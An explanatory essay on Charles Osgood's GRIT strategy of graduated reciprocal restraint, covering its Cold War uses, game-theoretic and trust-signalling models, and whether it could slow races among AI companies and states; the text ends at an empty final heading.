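# Graduated reciprocal restraint: Cold War unilateral initiatives as templates for slowing AI races

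## Why rivals keep racing, and what a unilateral step is meant to change

Graduated reciprocal restraint is a method of slowing an arms race without waiting for a treaty. One side announces and takes a small restraining step, invites the other to respond with restraint, and takes larger steps as the other side reciprocates. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed the method in 1962 and called it GRIT, for Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction. Historians often see it in two Cold War episodes. In 1963 President Kennedy's diplomacy led to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union each announced large withdrawals of nuclear weapons that no treaty required.

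The idea is now being applied to artificial intelligence. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping it. The heads of rival companies voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter in the same spirit. Voicing support is easy, but each company still has to worry that it will slow down and the others won't, a concern that long predates AI.

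### The security dilemma

Suppose a country fears its neighbour and builds missiles to deter an attack. The neighbour sees the missiles but can't be sure why they were built, and they could also be used to attack. So the neighbour builds more of its own, and the first country takes this as proof that it was right to be afraid. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which the measures one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe.

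In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that states struggle to cooperate because no authority above them can make and enforce rules. A policy that would benefit every state if all followed it may therefore ruin a state that follows it alone. As a result, even states that want only to keep what they have may arm against each other. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later assessment of Jervis's article, describes how this spiral can lead to war between states with compatible goals.

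Jervis thought the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack, and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. A border fortress, for example, is plainly defensive because it can't be used to invade. Defensive and offensive AI are hard to tell apart, because a model that finds holes in computer networks helps both the defender who wants to fix them and the intruder who wants to exploit them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that rivals can't easily count AI the way they count planes and missiles.

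### Two games that look alike

None of this establishes how badly each side wants to race, which matters most to anyone thinking of stopping first. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, offers two simple models.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the first to illustrate the case for racing before arguing against it. Two rivals, A and B, each choose to hold back or to race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers show only how each rival ranks the outcomes.

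| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both held back.

The second picture comes from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). The paper's printed table fits its argument only if B's payoff is read first. Here, A's payoff comes first, as above.

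| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by matching B's choice. If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Its older name is the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story in which hunters eat well if they work together to catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a hare, the rest get nothing.

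A unilateral initiative is a restraining step that A takes with no prior agreement that B will do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, even if B fully believes A's announcement, B races because it gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back, and A ends up with 0. In the assurance game, the same belief leads B to hold back, because that gives it 10 instead of 2. The step changes B's expectations but none of the payoffs in either table. On these numbers, B's trust threshold in the assurance game is one in nine, so B will hold back if it sees even a slightly better chance than that of A really holding back. A unilateral step can work as an invitation only in this second game, because B prefers to hold back if A does.

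The contrast is less sharp between real rivals, because they meet more than once. Suppose A and B play the first table round after round. Each can hold back for as long as the other does, and race in every round after a breach, but only if it can see what the other did. A side that races first gains 1 at once and loses 1 in every later round. If both sides give the next round at least half the weight of the present one, the repeated game has the structure of an assurance game, even though each round is a prisoner's dilemma.

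### Which game AI developers are playing

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines each economy's security as *U* = *m*(own) − *ψm*(rival), where *m* is capability and *ψ* is a positive rivalry coefficient. In this model, an economy that pauses alone loses security, so every economy cuts safety work to the minimum. The conclusion follows from the formula, but the formula has no term for a disaster that strikes both sides, so a reader who thinks such a disaster is likely has no reason to accept the conclusion.

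Katzke and Futerman start from the racers' own premise, that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything) would let its owner overpower any other military. They argue that such a powerful technology would give rivals a reason to attack before it is ready, endanger its maker if it escaped control, and give whoever runs it enormous power at home. They conclude that rational states should prefer mutual restraint. This argument requires both governments to see the danger, and Katzke and Futerman assume that states are well informed without arguing that real ones are.

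Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, and for racing together from 2 to 1, and conclude that racing no longer dominates. That conclusion is too strong. If side B holds back, side A does equally well either way, but if B races, A still does better by racing, since it gets 1 instead of 0. A would hold back only if it were certain that B would too. Their stronger argument, which the payoff table doesn't capture, is that the two choices aren't independent. A side that races persuades the other that it must race too, while holding back makes the other side more likely to do the same.

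A single game may not describe every AI race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models two states, one of them ahead, that either pause or race at a 15% risk of catastrophe. It varies the size of the lead, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and the uncertainty about what building superintelligence takes. When the cost of losing control is high enough, both states pause. When it is low and the two are nearly level, both race. Between these cases is an assurance game, in which the outcome depends on trust. In another case, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races on to overtake it, which should concern anyone who recommends that the leader go first.

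Fudenberg and Koh find a similar division between two profit-seeking companies. Each chooses a development speed between zero and one. Safety advances at a fixed speed *g*, below the maximum, and once the leading company's capability passes the safety threshold, a disaster that would end both companies' profits may strike at any time. Profit grows at rate *α* with a company's own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. Write *λ* for the effective hazard, a single figure for the risk that racing brings:

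- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is stable and lasting mutual pacing is not.
- If *λ* lies between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both are stable.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the companies get when both race instead of both pacing. The upper cutoff is the extra profit growth a company gets by racing instead of pacing when its rival will race regardless. Below the lower cutoff, both companies earn more when both race, even after accounting for disaster. They are therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, and they have no common interest in pacing that a signal could help them act on.

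The middle range is again an assurance game, and a company there cannot bring about mutual pacing just by slowing down. In one worked example, a company slightly ahead slows until its rival draws level. If the rival then slows too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader resumes the race and ends with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow, against 0.3448 had it never slowed, so the failed attempt costs it about 1.5%. Fudenberg and Koh chose the parameters to illustrate the middle range, so that figure is not an estimate for a real company, but the example shows that how much a first step costs is a separate question from whether it succeeds.

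The disagreement is mostly about how likely and how bad the rivals themselves think a shared disaster would be, but it may also depend on what they are asked to restrain. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

### Treaties, disarmament and the way between

Rivals usually seek mutual restraint through a negotiated agreement, which is slow because several steps must be completed before anyone stops. Negotiators must settle exactly what the limits cover, and meanwhile each side has a reason to keep building, if only to have something to trade away. They must also agree on verification, in which others check that each side is keeping its promise. Each country must then ratify the text, which in the United States takes two-thirds of the Senate. American and Soviet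 negotiators opened talks on the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty in 1982. The two presidents signed it in 1991, and it entered into force in 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

Verification is often the main obstacle to agreement. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to confirm compliance without seeing enough to endanger the state they inspect. Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI in general to fail this test because AI's military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart. They are more hopeful about controlling a project aimed at superintelligence, which they think would stand out.

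At the other extreme, one side can disarm without anyone's consent, and it can start immediately. But if the rival keeps racing, the side that disarmed gets a payoff of 0 in both tables. Because it asks for nothing in return, it also gives the rival no reason to follow quickly. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, similarly objected that a one-sided moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues quote this criticism and then answer it.

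Conditional unilateral restraint falls between the two. It begins without an agreement, as disarmament does, but the first step is small and later ones depend on reciprocation, meaning an act of restraint by the rival, of the same or another kind. Verbal agreement alone doesn't count. If the rival doesn't reciprocate, the initiator can stop or reverse the step, having lost little. The method's weakness is that a step small enough to be safe may also be small enough to ignore, and Osgood's rules are largely an attempt to deal with that.

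### What there is to slow down

A handful of companies are racing each other for customers, investment and technical leadership in AI, while the United States is racing China, or at least says it is. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people in all areas, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and they see Washington's repeated loosening of chip export controls as a sign that the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either. They fear the security dilemma again, because talk of a race may convince Beijing that it needs to start racing.

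The companies that matter most to both contests are the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. They can hold back at four stages. The first and usually the largest is pretraining, in which many specialised chips run for weeks or months while the model learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of text and other data. Later training makes the model useful. People or programs score its attempts at tasks such as writing software, and the training procedure adjusts it towards higher scores. Staff then use the model inside the company, sometimes to build its successor. Finally, the company releases it to customers.

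Restraint at one stage of development does not easily replace restraint at another. A company that delays a release keeps a dangerous tool from the public and gives up sales, but it can keep training the model and using it internally. Canceling a pretraining run slows the next generation of models, but the company can still improve its current generation with further training. Limits on internal use may slow a company more than outsiders would guess, if coding agents already matter as much to AI engineering as Rendall and colleagues believe. A rival therefore learns little from an announced "pause", like those of 2026, until the company says which stage it covers.

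### Commerce, secrecy and speed

Even if GRIT worked between nuclear powers, there are three reasons to doubt that it will carry over to AI. The first is commercial pressure. A government saves money when it stops building missiles; Katzke and Futerman cite Coe and Vaynman's calculation that one year of world military spending could have ended world poverty. But a company that stops improving its models risks its income, because the models are its product. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, development has no direct cost and raises profit. Real development is very expensive, so the model overstates the temptation to keep going, but if a company pauses, its rival's product still gets better.

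Secrecy is a harder problem with AI than it was with missiles in silos. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model so that a company's internal capability stays hidden for a fixed lag, until it releases the AI model. The longer the lag, the bigger the lead a cheat can build before its rival finds out. In the middle range of risk, where an invitation helps most, pacing survives only if the lag stays below a limit. They also assume that an AI model creates no danger before release, which leaves out accidents inside the company.

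Speed is another problem, because an exchange of initiatives takes time. One side must announce a step, wait for an answer and then take a larger step. Nuclear arsenals took years to build, so waiting a few months made little difference. If an AI company waits that long, its rival may catch up, and Rendall and colleagues take seriously the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems in ever faster cycles. Delay also weakens the willingness to cooperate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader whose capability has run too far ahead of safety keeps racing, even under the strategy that favours pacing, because waiting for safety to catch up is no longer worthwhile.

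## How Osgood's GRIT strategy works, rule by rule

Osgood taught psychology and communications at the University of Illinois and approached the arms race as a problem in how people think about enemies. He published an early version of his proposal as *Suggestions for winning the real war with communism* (1959). In October 1961 he spoke to Tocsin, a peace group at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he described a unilateral initiative as a peaceful activity, military or otherwise, that "offers a template for equivalent activities on the other side". He published the book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* in 1962. In *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, Osgood (1983) recalled that he found the acronym GRIT while doodling at a conference and liked it because the strategy takes determination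 and patience.

### Why each side misreads the other

Osgood thought people hold ideas in mind more easily when the parts match in feeling, a habit he called "psycho-logic". In experiments, people joined matching descriptions, such as "tall and strong", much faster than clashing ones, such as "tall but weak". He argued that the same habit turns any rival into a villain, because if we are good and fair, they must be bad and unfair. Citizens see a sensible precaution when their own government sends troops to a friendly country on its enemy's border, but they see aggression when the enemy does the same.

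In Jervis's security dilemma, each side arms because it can't be sure what the other intends. Osgood was more pessimistic, because he thought people who already see the rival as a villain may misread even good evidence. He recalled that in the 1960s many Americans struggled to believe that the Soviet Union and China had become enemies, and suspected a Communist trick. He also argued that stress makes people fall back on their strongest habits, so a frightened government is least able to think of a new policy just when it needs one. GRIT therefore starts by lowering tension and leaves the largest cuts for later.

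The experiments are weak evidence for all this. We can't infer much about how a defence ministry interprets a troop movement from how fast someone joins two adjectives, and Osgood's examples from world affairs are anecdotes. But GRIT depends only on the modest claim that each side excuses in itself what it condemns in the other, which is plausible without the experiments.

Osgood was also hopeful because an arms race already runs on unilateral steps, in which one side builds, the other responds, and the steps grow. He proposed to keep this pattern and change only its direction, which he called "an arms race in reverse". At Harvard he gave a recent example, in which the Soviet Union had made a conciliatory gesture over an American spy plane, the RB-47, and Kennedy had repeated that flights by another, the U-2, had stopped. Osgood said that editorials about both countries changed markedly afterwards.

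The two directions aren't quite symmetrical, though, because a government may lose nothing by ignoring a rival's conciliatory step but may put itself in danger by ignoring a new missile. In an ordinary arms race, fear creates pressure to respond, and many of Osgood's rules are meant to create that pressure for conciliatory steps.

### The rules and their reasons

Osgood revised his list over the years. In 1987 the American magazine Clinton St. Quarterly quoted six ground rules from his 1962 book, while his 1983 account has ten. By 1980 he put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator if its rival cheats, according to *Just GRIT and Bear It*, in which the arms-control researcher Sarah Bidgood argues for reviving the strategy between the United States and Russia.

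The initiator begins by announcing the whole change of policy. Osgood insisted on this because he thought threats and promises destroy each other's credibility, so a country can't convincingly withdraw troops one week and threaten war the next. Its leaders need to control conciliation as tightly as they would a war, because a stray act by a general or a minister may undo it.

The initiator then announces each step publicly, some time before taking it, and presents it as part of the policy, because even a withdrawal can alarm a rival if it is unexplained. The first step has to be modest. Osgood feared that a sudden large concession would look like a loss of confidence and encourage the rival to be more aggressive. In 1962 he added that the rival should be unable to predict a step's kind, place or timing before the announcement, presumably so that it couldn't dismiss the step in advance.

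Each announcement invites the rival to reciprocate but leaves the form open. Osgood thought that a precise request would sound like a demand backed by a threat. Bunn (2023) adds in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* that when tension is high, the rival will probably think any specific demand asks too much. Osgood also believed that nothing softens a rival's attitude as much as its own voluntary act of restraint. But if almost anything can count as reciprocation, the initiator may mistake a routine budget cut for a response, or miss a real one.

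The initiator takes each announced step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything. Each step should be safe to take alone, so waiting for a promise would add little safety and lose the best evidence of sincerity. The initiator then continues with more small steps for a considerable time, even if the rival doesn't respond. Osgood compared this to "the steady pounding on a nail" and admitted that it horrified most military men.

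Steps should also be easy to check, so the initiator begins with steps its rival can already observe. Osgood expected these steps to reduce suspicion gradually, until both sides would accept closer inspection.

Throughout GRIT, the initiator keeps enough nuclear weapons to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker, and enough conventional forces to meet a smaller attack in kind. Osgood thought the nuclear deterrent provided the security needed to take limited risks, but he wanted it to be no larger than deterrence required and clearly meant for retaliation. At Harvard, he suggested making the American early-warning system work in both directions to show that the United States didn't intend to strike first. He accepted rough parity in conventional forces where the two sides faced each other, but thought both could reduce their forces, starting in the calmest regions.

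The initiator also varies the type and location of its steps. If it made every cut in its submarine fleet, or every withdrawal in Europe, it would become weak there. It would also press its rival on the same point each time and leave the rival fewer ways to reply. The 1962 list therefore includes cultural, scientific, economic and legal steps as well as military ones.

The initiator can take a larger step only if the rival's answers are genuine and large enough. Otherwise, it continues with steps of about the same risk. Bunn's earlier summary, the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), adds that the initiator can reverse its steps without major harm if they fail. Osgood's ten rules don't mention reversal, but they limit the danger by keeping each step small and the deterrent intact. A step that is easy to undo may also be less convincing.

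Finally, if the rival makes a hostile move, the initiator gives what Bunn calls a "measured response". It should be strong enough to show that conciliation isn't weakness, but mild enough to leave room for further progress. This is hard to reconcile with Osgood's warning against mixing threats and promises. The best way to do so is to confine the response to the place and scale of the attack and continue the general policy.

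### Five moves between two rivals

Suppose two nuclear-armed countries, A and B, share a long border and dispute an island. A has 400 missiles and calculates that 150 would be enough to deter any attack.

1. In January, A's president declares a policy of reducing tension. She announces that A will stop test flights of its newest missile on 1 March, and invites B to respond in any way it likes. B's newspapers call this a trick. A stops on 1 March anyway, and B's radars can confirm it.
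2. By May, B has done nothing. A announces another step of about the same size in a different field and then takes it, pulling a regiment back from the quietest part of the border while B's patrols watch.
3. In July, B cancels its annual naval exercise. A accepts this as reciprocation, although it is a different kind of restraint, and announces that it will retire 20 missiles in October.
4. In September, B lands troops on the disputed island. A sends a similar force to a neighbouring island that it already holds, and says that these troops will leave when B's do. In October it retires the 20 missiles on schedule, because the remaining 380 are still far more than it needs.
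5. In November, B withdraws and A does too. A then announces a new step, no larger than the last one, since B has only undone its own provocation.

A can't easily tell from B's acts alone why B cancelled the exercise or landed troops. The exchange looks tidy because a reader can assume that B cancelled the exercise in response to A, but B may just have been saving fuel. It may also have landed troops because it took A's restraint for weakness. October would be difficult for A's president too, because even if the arithmetic favoured retiring the missiles, she would have to defend doing so while B's soldiers occupied the island.

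### Tit-for-tat, appeasement and disarmament

GRIT resembles tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates first and then copies its rival's last move. But if B does nothing, a tit-for-tat player would resume its missile tests in May, whereas A, following GRIT, takes another small step. This persistence is useful when the sides misread each other. If one tit-for-tat player mistakes restraint for a breach, it retaliates, the other retaliates back, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. A GRIT player can end the cycle by offering restraint again, but a rival who intends to cheat can exploit that patience.

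Appeasement means giving a rival what it demands in the hope of satisfying it. In GRIT, the initiator chooses the concession, keeps its defences and responds to attacks, but the rival may not notice the difference. In *Reply*, Collins (1999) defends an earlier article comparing the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's military concessions to GRIT. He thinks the Reagan administration pocketed these concessions and credited its own tough negotiating for them. Collins calls Gorbachev's use of the strategy "perhaps unconscious", so the episode is an imperfect test of Osgood's rules, but it shows how a rival can accept restraint and misread the reason for it.

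The 1960 arms-control issue of *Daedalus* included the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm's "The Case for Unilateral Disarmament" and the economist Thomas Schelling's "Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization". Osgood's position lay between theirs. In *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965), the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz distinguished such initiatives from unilateral disarmament, in which a country quickly and completely dismantles its forces, or at least its nuclear arsenal, and expects its rival to see reason and do the same. He also described unilateral arms limitation, in which a country sets its own ceilings, publishes a schedule for reaching them, and often says what it will do if others take advantage.

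### The early objections

Horowitz's article, subtitled "A Strategy in Search of a Theory", appeared in the journal *Diogenes*. He was sympathetic to unilateral initiatives and thought it premature to abandon them, but he doubted several assumptions he attributed to their advocates. The advocates he discussed included Fromm, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the political scientist Mulford Sibley as well as Osgood, so not all of his objections apply equally well to GRIT.

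He argued that the strategy depended on the American and Soviet systems becoming more alike. He thought ideology and national interest would keep the two countries apart even if their economies converged. He also accused the advocates of assuming that altruism is as strong as egoism. Neither objection weakens Osgood's rules much. Each side stays armed and takes only the steps it considers safe, so two selfish governments that shared only a fear of nuclear war could follow the rules.

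Horowitz's objection about irrationality was stronger. He wrote that officials under stress behave irrationally, and a highly rational policy may not work on them. Osgood could reply that he had designed GRIT for such people, since he expected them to think better as tension fell. But under Osgood's own theory, if psycho-logic makes a rival's every act look wicked, the first conciliatory steps will look like tricks too. His only remedy is to repeat them until the other side can no longer explain them away, and his theory provides no way to estimate how long that might take.

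Opposition at home also worried Horowitz. Sibley hoped the labour movement would support disarmament, but Horowitz expected workers in arms factories to be hostile because they would fear for their jobs. Osgood saw the problem too, and in 1983 he blamed the arms industry and the military for "scare campaigns" timed to votes in Congress. He said that change had to come from enlightened leaders at the top, but this hardly solves the problem, because those leaders depend on the same voters.

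They also disagreed about whether negotiations or unilateral initiatives should come first. Horowitz believed unilateral initiatives would become more feasible once the rivals were negotiating, and he recommended joint measures such as agreements to prevent accidental war and stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Osgood had told his Harvard audience that disarmament talks seemed futile in the prevailing atmosphere. In his book he called GRIT "more like courtship than marriage", a way to create the trust that negotiators need. The choice may be less stark than either man suggested, since Kennedy's advisers consulted the Soviets informally before his 1963 speech.

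The most common objection was that GRIT is too risky. Osgood replied that escalation is more dangerous and that doing nothing is dangerous too, whereas in GRIT "the risk comes in small packages". In 1961, according to The Harvard Crimson, he complained that the government spent far less on devising initiatives than on paying experts to predict their failure.

But the losses from small steps add up. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, a side that holds back while its rival races loses 2 per round. Suppose each GRIT step is a tenth of full restraint, loses a tenth as much, and stays in force. If the rival never answers, the initiator loses 0.2 in the first round, then 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. After four rounds it has lost 2, as much as a tit-for-tat player loses in total to a rival that always races. After ten rounds it has lost 11. So Osgood's claim that the risk stays roughly constant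 is true of each new step, but not of the total unless the initiator withdraws earlier steps. In military affairs the minimum deterrent limits the total, but Osgood didn't say how many steps should go unanswered before an initiator gives up.

Bidgood cites the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, who objects that GRIT has no mechanism to ensure that a rival who was trustworthy in small matters will stay trustworthy when the stakes are higher. The temptation to cheat grows with each successful round. A patient rival could match every small step, wait for a large one, and then exploit it. Osgood's rule that steps should grow with the rival's record doesn't solve this, because matching small steps is weak evidence of how the rival will behave when it could gain more by cheating. The deterrent still limits how much the initiator can lose, which may be why Osgood gave self-protection more weight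 in his later lists.

### Proposals to revive GRIT

Several writers have recommended GRIT for present conflicts. In a 2013 post for the Belfer Center, Bunn, a nuclear-policy scholar at Harvard, proposed that President Obama make a substantial unilateral gesture towards Iran and promise more if Iran reciprocated. Bidgood thought GRIT suited the military budget cuts she expected after the Covid-19 pandemic. She also thought it had an advantage over traditional treaties. If each country chooses its own steps, the cuts needn't be identical, and more than two countries can take part.

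Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made GRIT more urgent but harder to argue for. That June, an article on the American news site Common Dreams (2022) presented GRIT as an alternative to escalation in Ukraine, and compared the case for escalating to the official deceptions that prolonged the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan. The Basel Peace Office, a disarmament group, identifies the article's author as the psychologist Marc Pilisuk. GRIT's defenders have to explain how small steps would work during a full-scale war, when even a brief pause may help one side more than the other.

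Bunn addressed this difficulty more directly in 2023, acknowledging that Kennedy had spoken after the Soviet missiles left Cuba, whereas Russia was still fighting in Ukraine. Even so, he thought the United States could safely take some of its nuclear missiles off alert, promise not to place missiles within a few minutes' flight of Moscow or Beijing, and open its uranium-enrichment and plutonium-reprocessing plants to inspectors. It could also invite Russian or Chinese experts to monitor the experiments it uses to maintain its weapons, to check that it was obeying the nuclear test ban. President Biden had already promised that the United States wouldn't carry out anti-satellite missile tests that scatter debris in orbit. Scores of countries joined him, but by the time Bunn wrote, Russia and China had not.

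The latest attempt at reciprocal restraint concerned New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, which was due to expire on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *On Nuclear Disarmament* recounts that on 22 September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms-control experts, saw the offer as an opening for negotiations and noted that arms control has sometimes relied on unilateral declarations.

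Putin's offer was not GRIT, however, because he made Russia's restraint depend on American restraint and specified exactly what the United States had to do. Under Osgood's rules, Russia would have announced that it would keep to the limits for a fixed period whatever the United States did, and let Washington choose its own reply. The offer also kept existing limits without lowering them.

President Trump at first said the offer sounded "like a good idea". But the United States never formally replied, and Trump rejected the offer on the day New START expired, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*. Albertson (2026), in *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires*, adds that on the same day the press reported an agreement to discuss updating the treaty over the next six months, and Trump promised a "new,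 improved, and modernized" replacement.

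## When a rival should believe a conciliatory step

President Putin's 2025 offer to keep to New START's limits could have come from a government that wanted restraint, or from one that had no plans to exceed the limits that year and hoped to hold the United States back. Either might have made the offer in the same words. The recipient of a conciliatory step has to judge how likely each kind of rival was to take it, and how sure it needs to be before showing restraint in return.

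### How much trust restraint requires

Take two rivals, A and B. A doesn't know whether B is honest and will hold back if A does, or is an exploiter that will race while A holds back. Let *a* be what A gains by holding back instead of racing if B is honest, and *b* what A loses by holding back instead of racing if B is an exploiter. If *p* is the probability that B is honest, restraint is worth the risk when *pa* is at least (1 − *p*)*b*. Rearranging this gives the trust threshold:

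*p* ≥ *b*/(*a* + *b*)

In the assurance game from the first section, *a* is 8 and *b* is 1, which gives the threshold of one in nine. The threshold in a real rivalry may be much higher. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 6, it is 6/8, or 0.75. If A thinks B is as likely to be an exploiter as not, its belief starts at 0.5, below the threshold, so it races. These numbers and those worked out below are illustrations, not estimates for any real rivalry.

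A can close this gap without learning anything about B by keeping a strong deterrent. If the deterrent cuts A's possible loss from 6 to 2, the threshold falls to 0.5 and A can hold back at once. Osgood's rule that the initiator should stay well armed therefore makes restraint possible at lower levels of trust. If A lacks such a deterrent, B has to raise A's belief.

### What a single step can prove

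Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argued that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. In his account, both kinds suffer equally when a rival exploits them, but only the untrustworthy kind gives up a chance to exploit by cooperating. For example, a country with no wish to invade its neighbour loses little by scrapping its landing craft, while a country planning an invasion would have to abandon its plan. Scrapping them is therefore a costly signal, an act by which an exploiter would lose too much. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that such a signal must be costly for a dishonest sender but need not be costly for an honest one.

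Suppose an honest B would certainly take a conciliatory step, and an exploiter would take it with probability *q*. If A starts at even odds that B is honest, its belief after seeing the step should be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5*q*), or 1/(1 + *q*). One step persuades A only if this belief reaches 0.75, which requires *q* to be at most one third. If an exploiter would take the step six times in ten, A's belief rises only to 0.625 and A keeps racing.

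If A is more suspicious, it needs much better evidence. With a starting belief of 0.2, the same step is good enough evidence only if an exploiter would take it at most one time in twelve.

The calculation also assumes that honest rivals always take the step, which Yoder gives reasons to doubt. The signals scholars usually recommend, such as cutting forces, passing up easy expansion and buying only defensive weapons, can all leave an honest state weaker against its other enemies. Honest states may therefore stick to weaker signals, which are easier to fake. If A starts at even odds and honest rivals would take a step only 60% of the time, the step persuades A only if exploiters would take it at most 20% of the time.

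### When a series of steps persuades

GRIT relies on many small steps, and each may be weak evidence. The table shows how A's belief changes as B takes steps that an exploiter would fake with probability 0.6, under two assumptions about how exploiters behave.

| Steps B has taken | Exploiter decides on each step independently | Exploiter who fakes the first step fakes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
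| 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.735 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.822 | 0.625 |

In the middle column, the chance that an exploiter fakes all three steps is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. A's belief therefore rises to 1/1.216, or 0.82, and passes the threshold at the third step. In the right-hand column, six exploiters in ten are patient enough to fake everything and the other four fake nothing. The first step rules out the impatient ones, but the rest behave exactly like an honest rival, so A's belief stays at 0.625 however many steps follow.

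This supports Osgood's rule that the steps should vary. If B only ever retires old bombers, an exploiter who can retire the first without hurting its plans can probably retire the rest too. Pulling back troops, opening a laboratory to inspectors and stopping missile tests would interfere with different plans, so an exploiter is more likely to refuse one of them. But varied steps aren't necessarily independent tests, because an exploiter counting on one decisive weapon can give up everything else.

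A can therefore be wrong to trust a long friendly record. If A assumes the steps are independent, its belief in B's good faith reaches 0.82 after three steps, and it holds back. But if all exploiters are the patient kind, the true probability of good faith is 0.625, and A loses an average of 1 by holding back (0.625 × 2 − 0.375 × 6 = −1). This calculation quantifies Wheeler's objection that a rival who is trustworthy in small matters may not be when the stakes rise.

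A can also encourage this kind of deception by being generous. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024) presents a model, illustrated with British foreign policy before the First World War, in which a state that reliably rewards cooperation gives hostile states a strong reason to cooperate. The state therefore gets more cooperation but learns less from it about its rivals' intentions. A less responsive state learns more but loses the restraint that hostile rivals would have shown to earn the reward. Because GRIT promises larger steps in return for reciprocation, A faces the same tradeoff when using it. An exploiter's restraint is real while it lasts, but A shouldn't treat it as proof of good faith.

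### How large the first step should be

Kydd later modelled this problem as a two-round game. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) uses a version in which an honest player gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 for exploiting a cooperator, 0 if neither cooperates, and −1 if the other player exploits it. An exploiter has the same payoffs except that it gets 2 for exploiting a cooperator and 1 for mutual cooperation. An honest player's trust threshold in a single round is therefore one half. The first round multiplies these payoffs by *α*, which sets its stakes relative to the second round.

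When the first-round stakes are low, exploiters are tempted to cooperate, because they give up little and may get to exploit a trusting player in the second round. Honest players are afraid to cooperate if the stakes are too high. In a range between the two, only honest players cooperate, so the first move shows which type a player is.

The payoffs determine that range. Let *t* be the initial probability that the other player is honest. Cooperating in the first round lowers an exploiter's payoff by *α* whatever the other player does, and raises its second-round payoff by 2 if the other player is honest. It won't fake honesty if *α* is at least 2*t*. An honest player gains *α* by cooperating with another honest player, loses *α* by cooperating with an exploiter, and has a chance *t* of getting 2 in the second round. When *t* is below one half, it is willing to cooperate if *α* is no more than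 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

If *t* is one third, the first round can be worth between 0.67 and 2 times as much as the second. If *t* is one tenth, it has to be worth between 0.20 and 0.25 times as much. Kydd concluded that honest players can find a suitable first step "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", and the formula supports this because its upper limit is always above its lower one. But very suspicious rivals have little room for error, and real governments don't know *t* or the other side's payoffs. When Yoder and Haynes had people play the game, initial distrust hindered cooperation far more than Kydd's theory predicts.

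### Reversible steps are easy to fake

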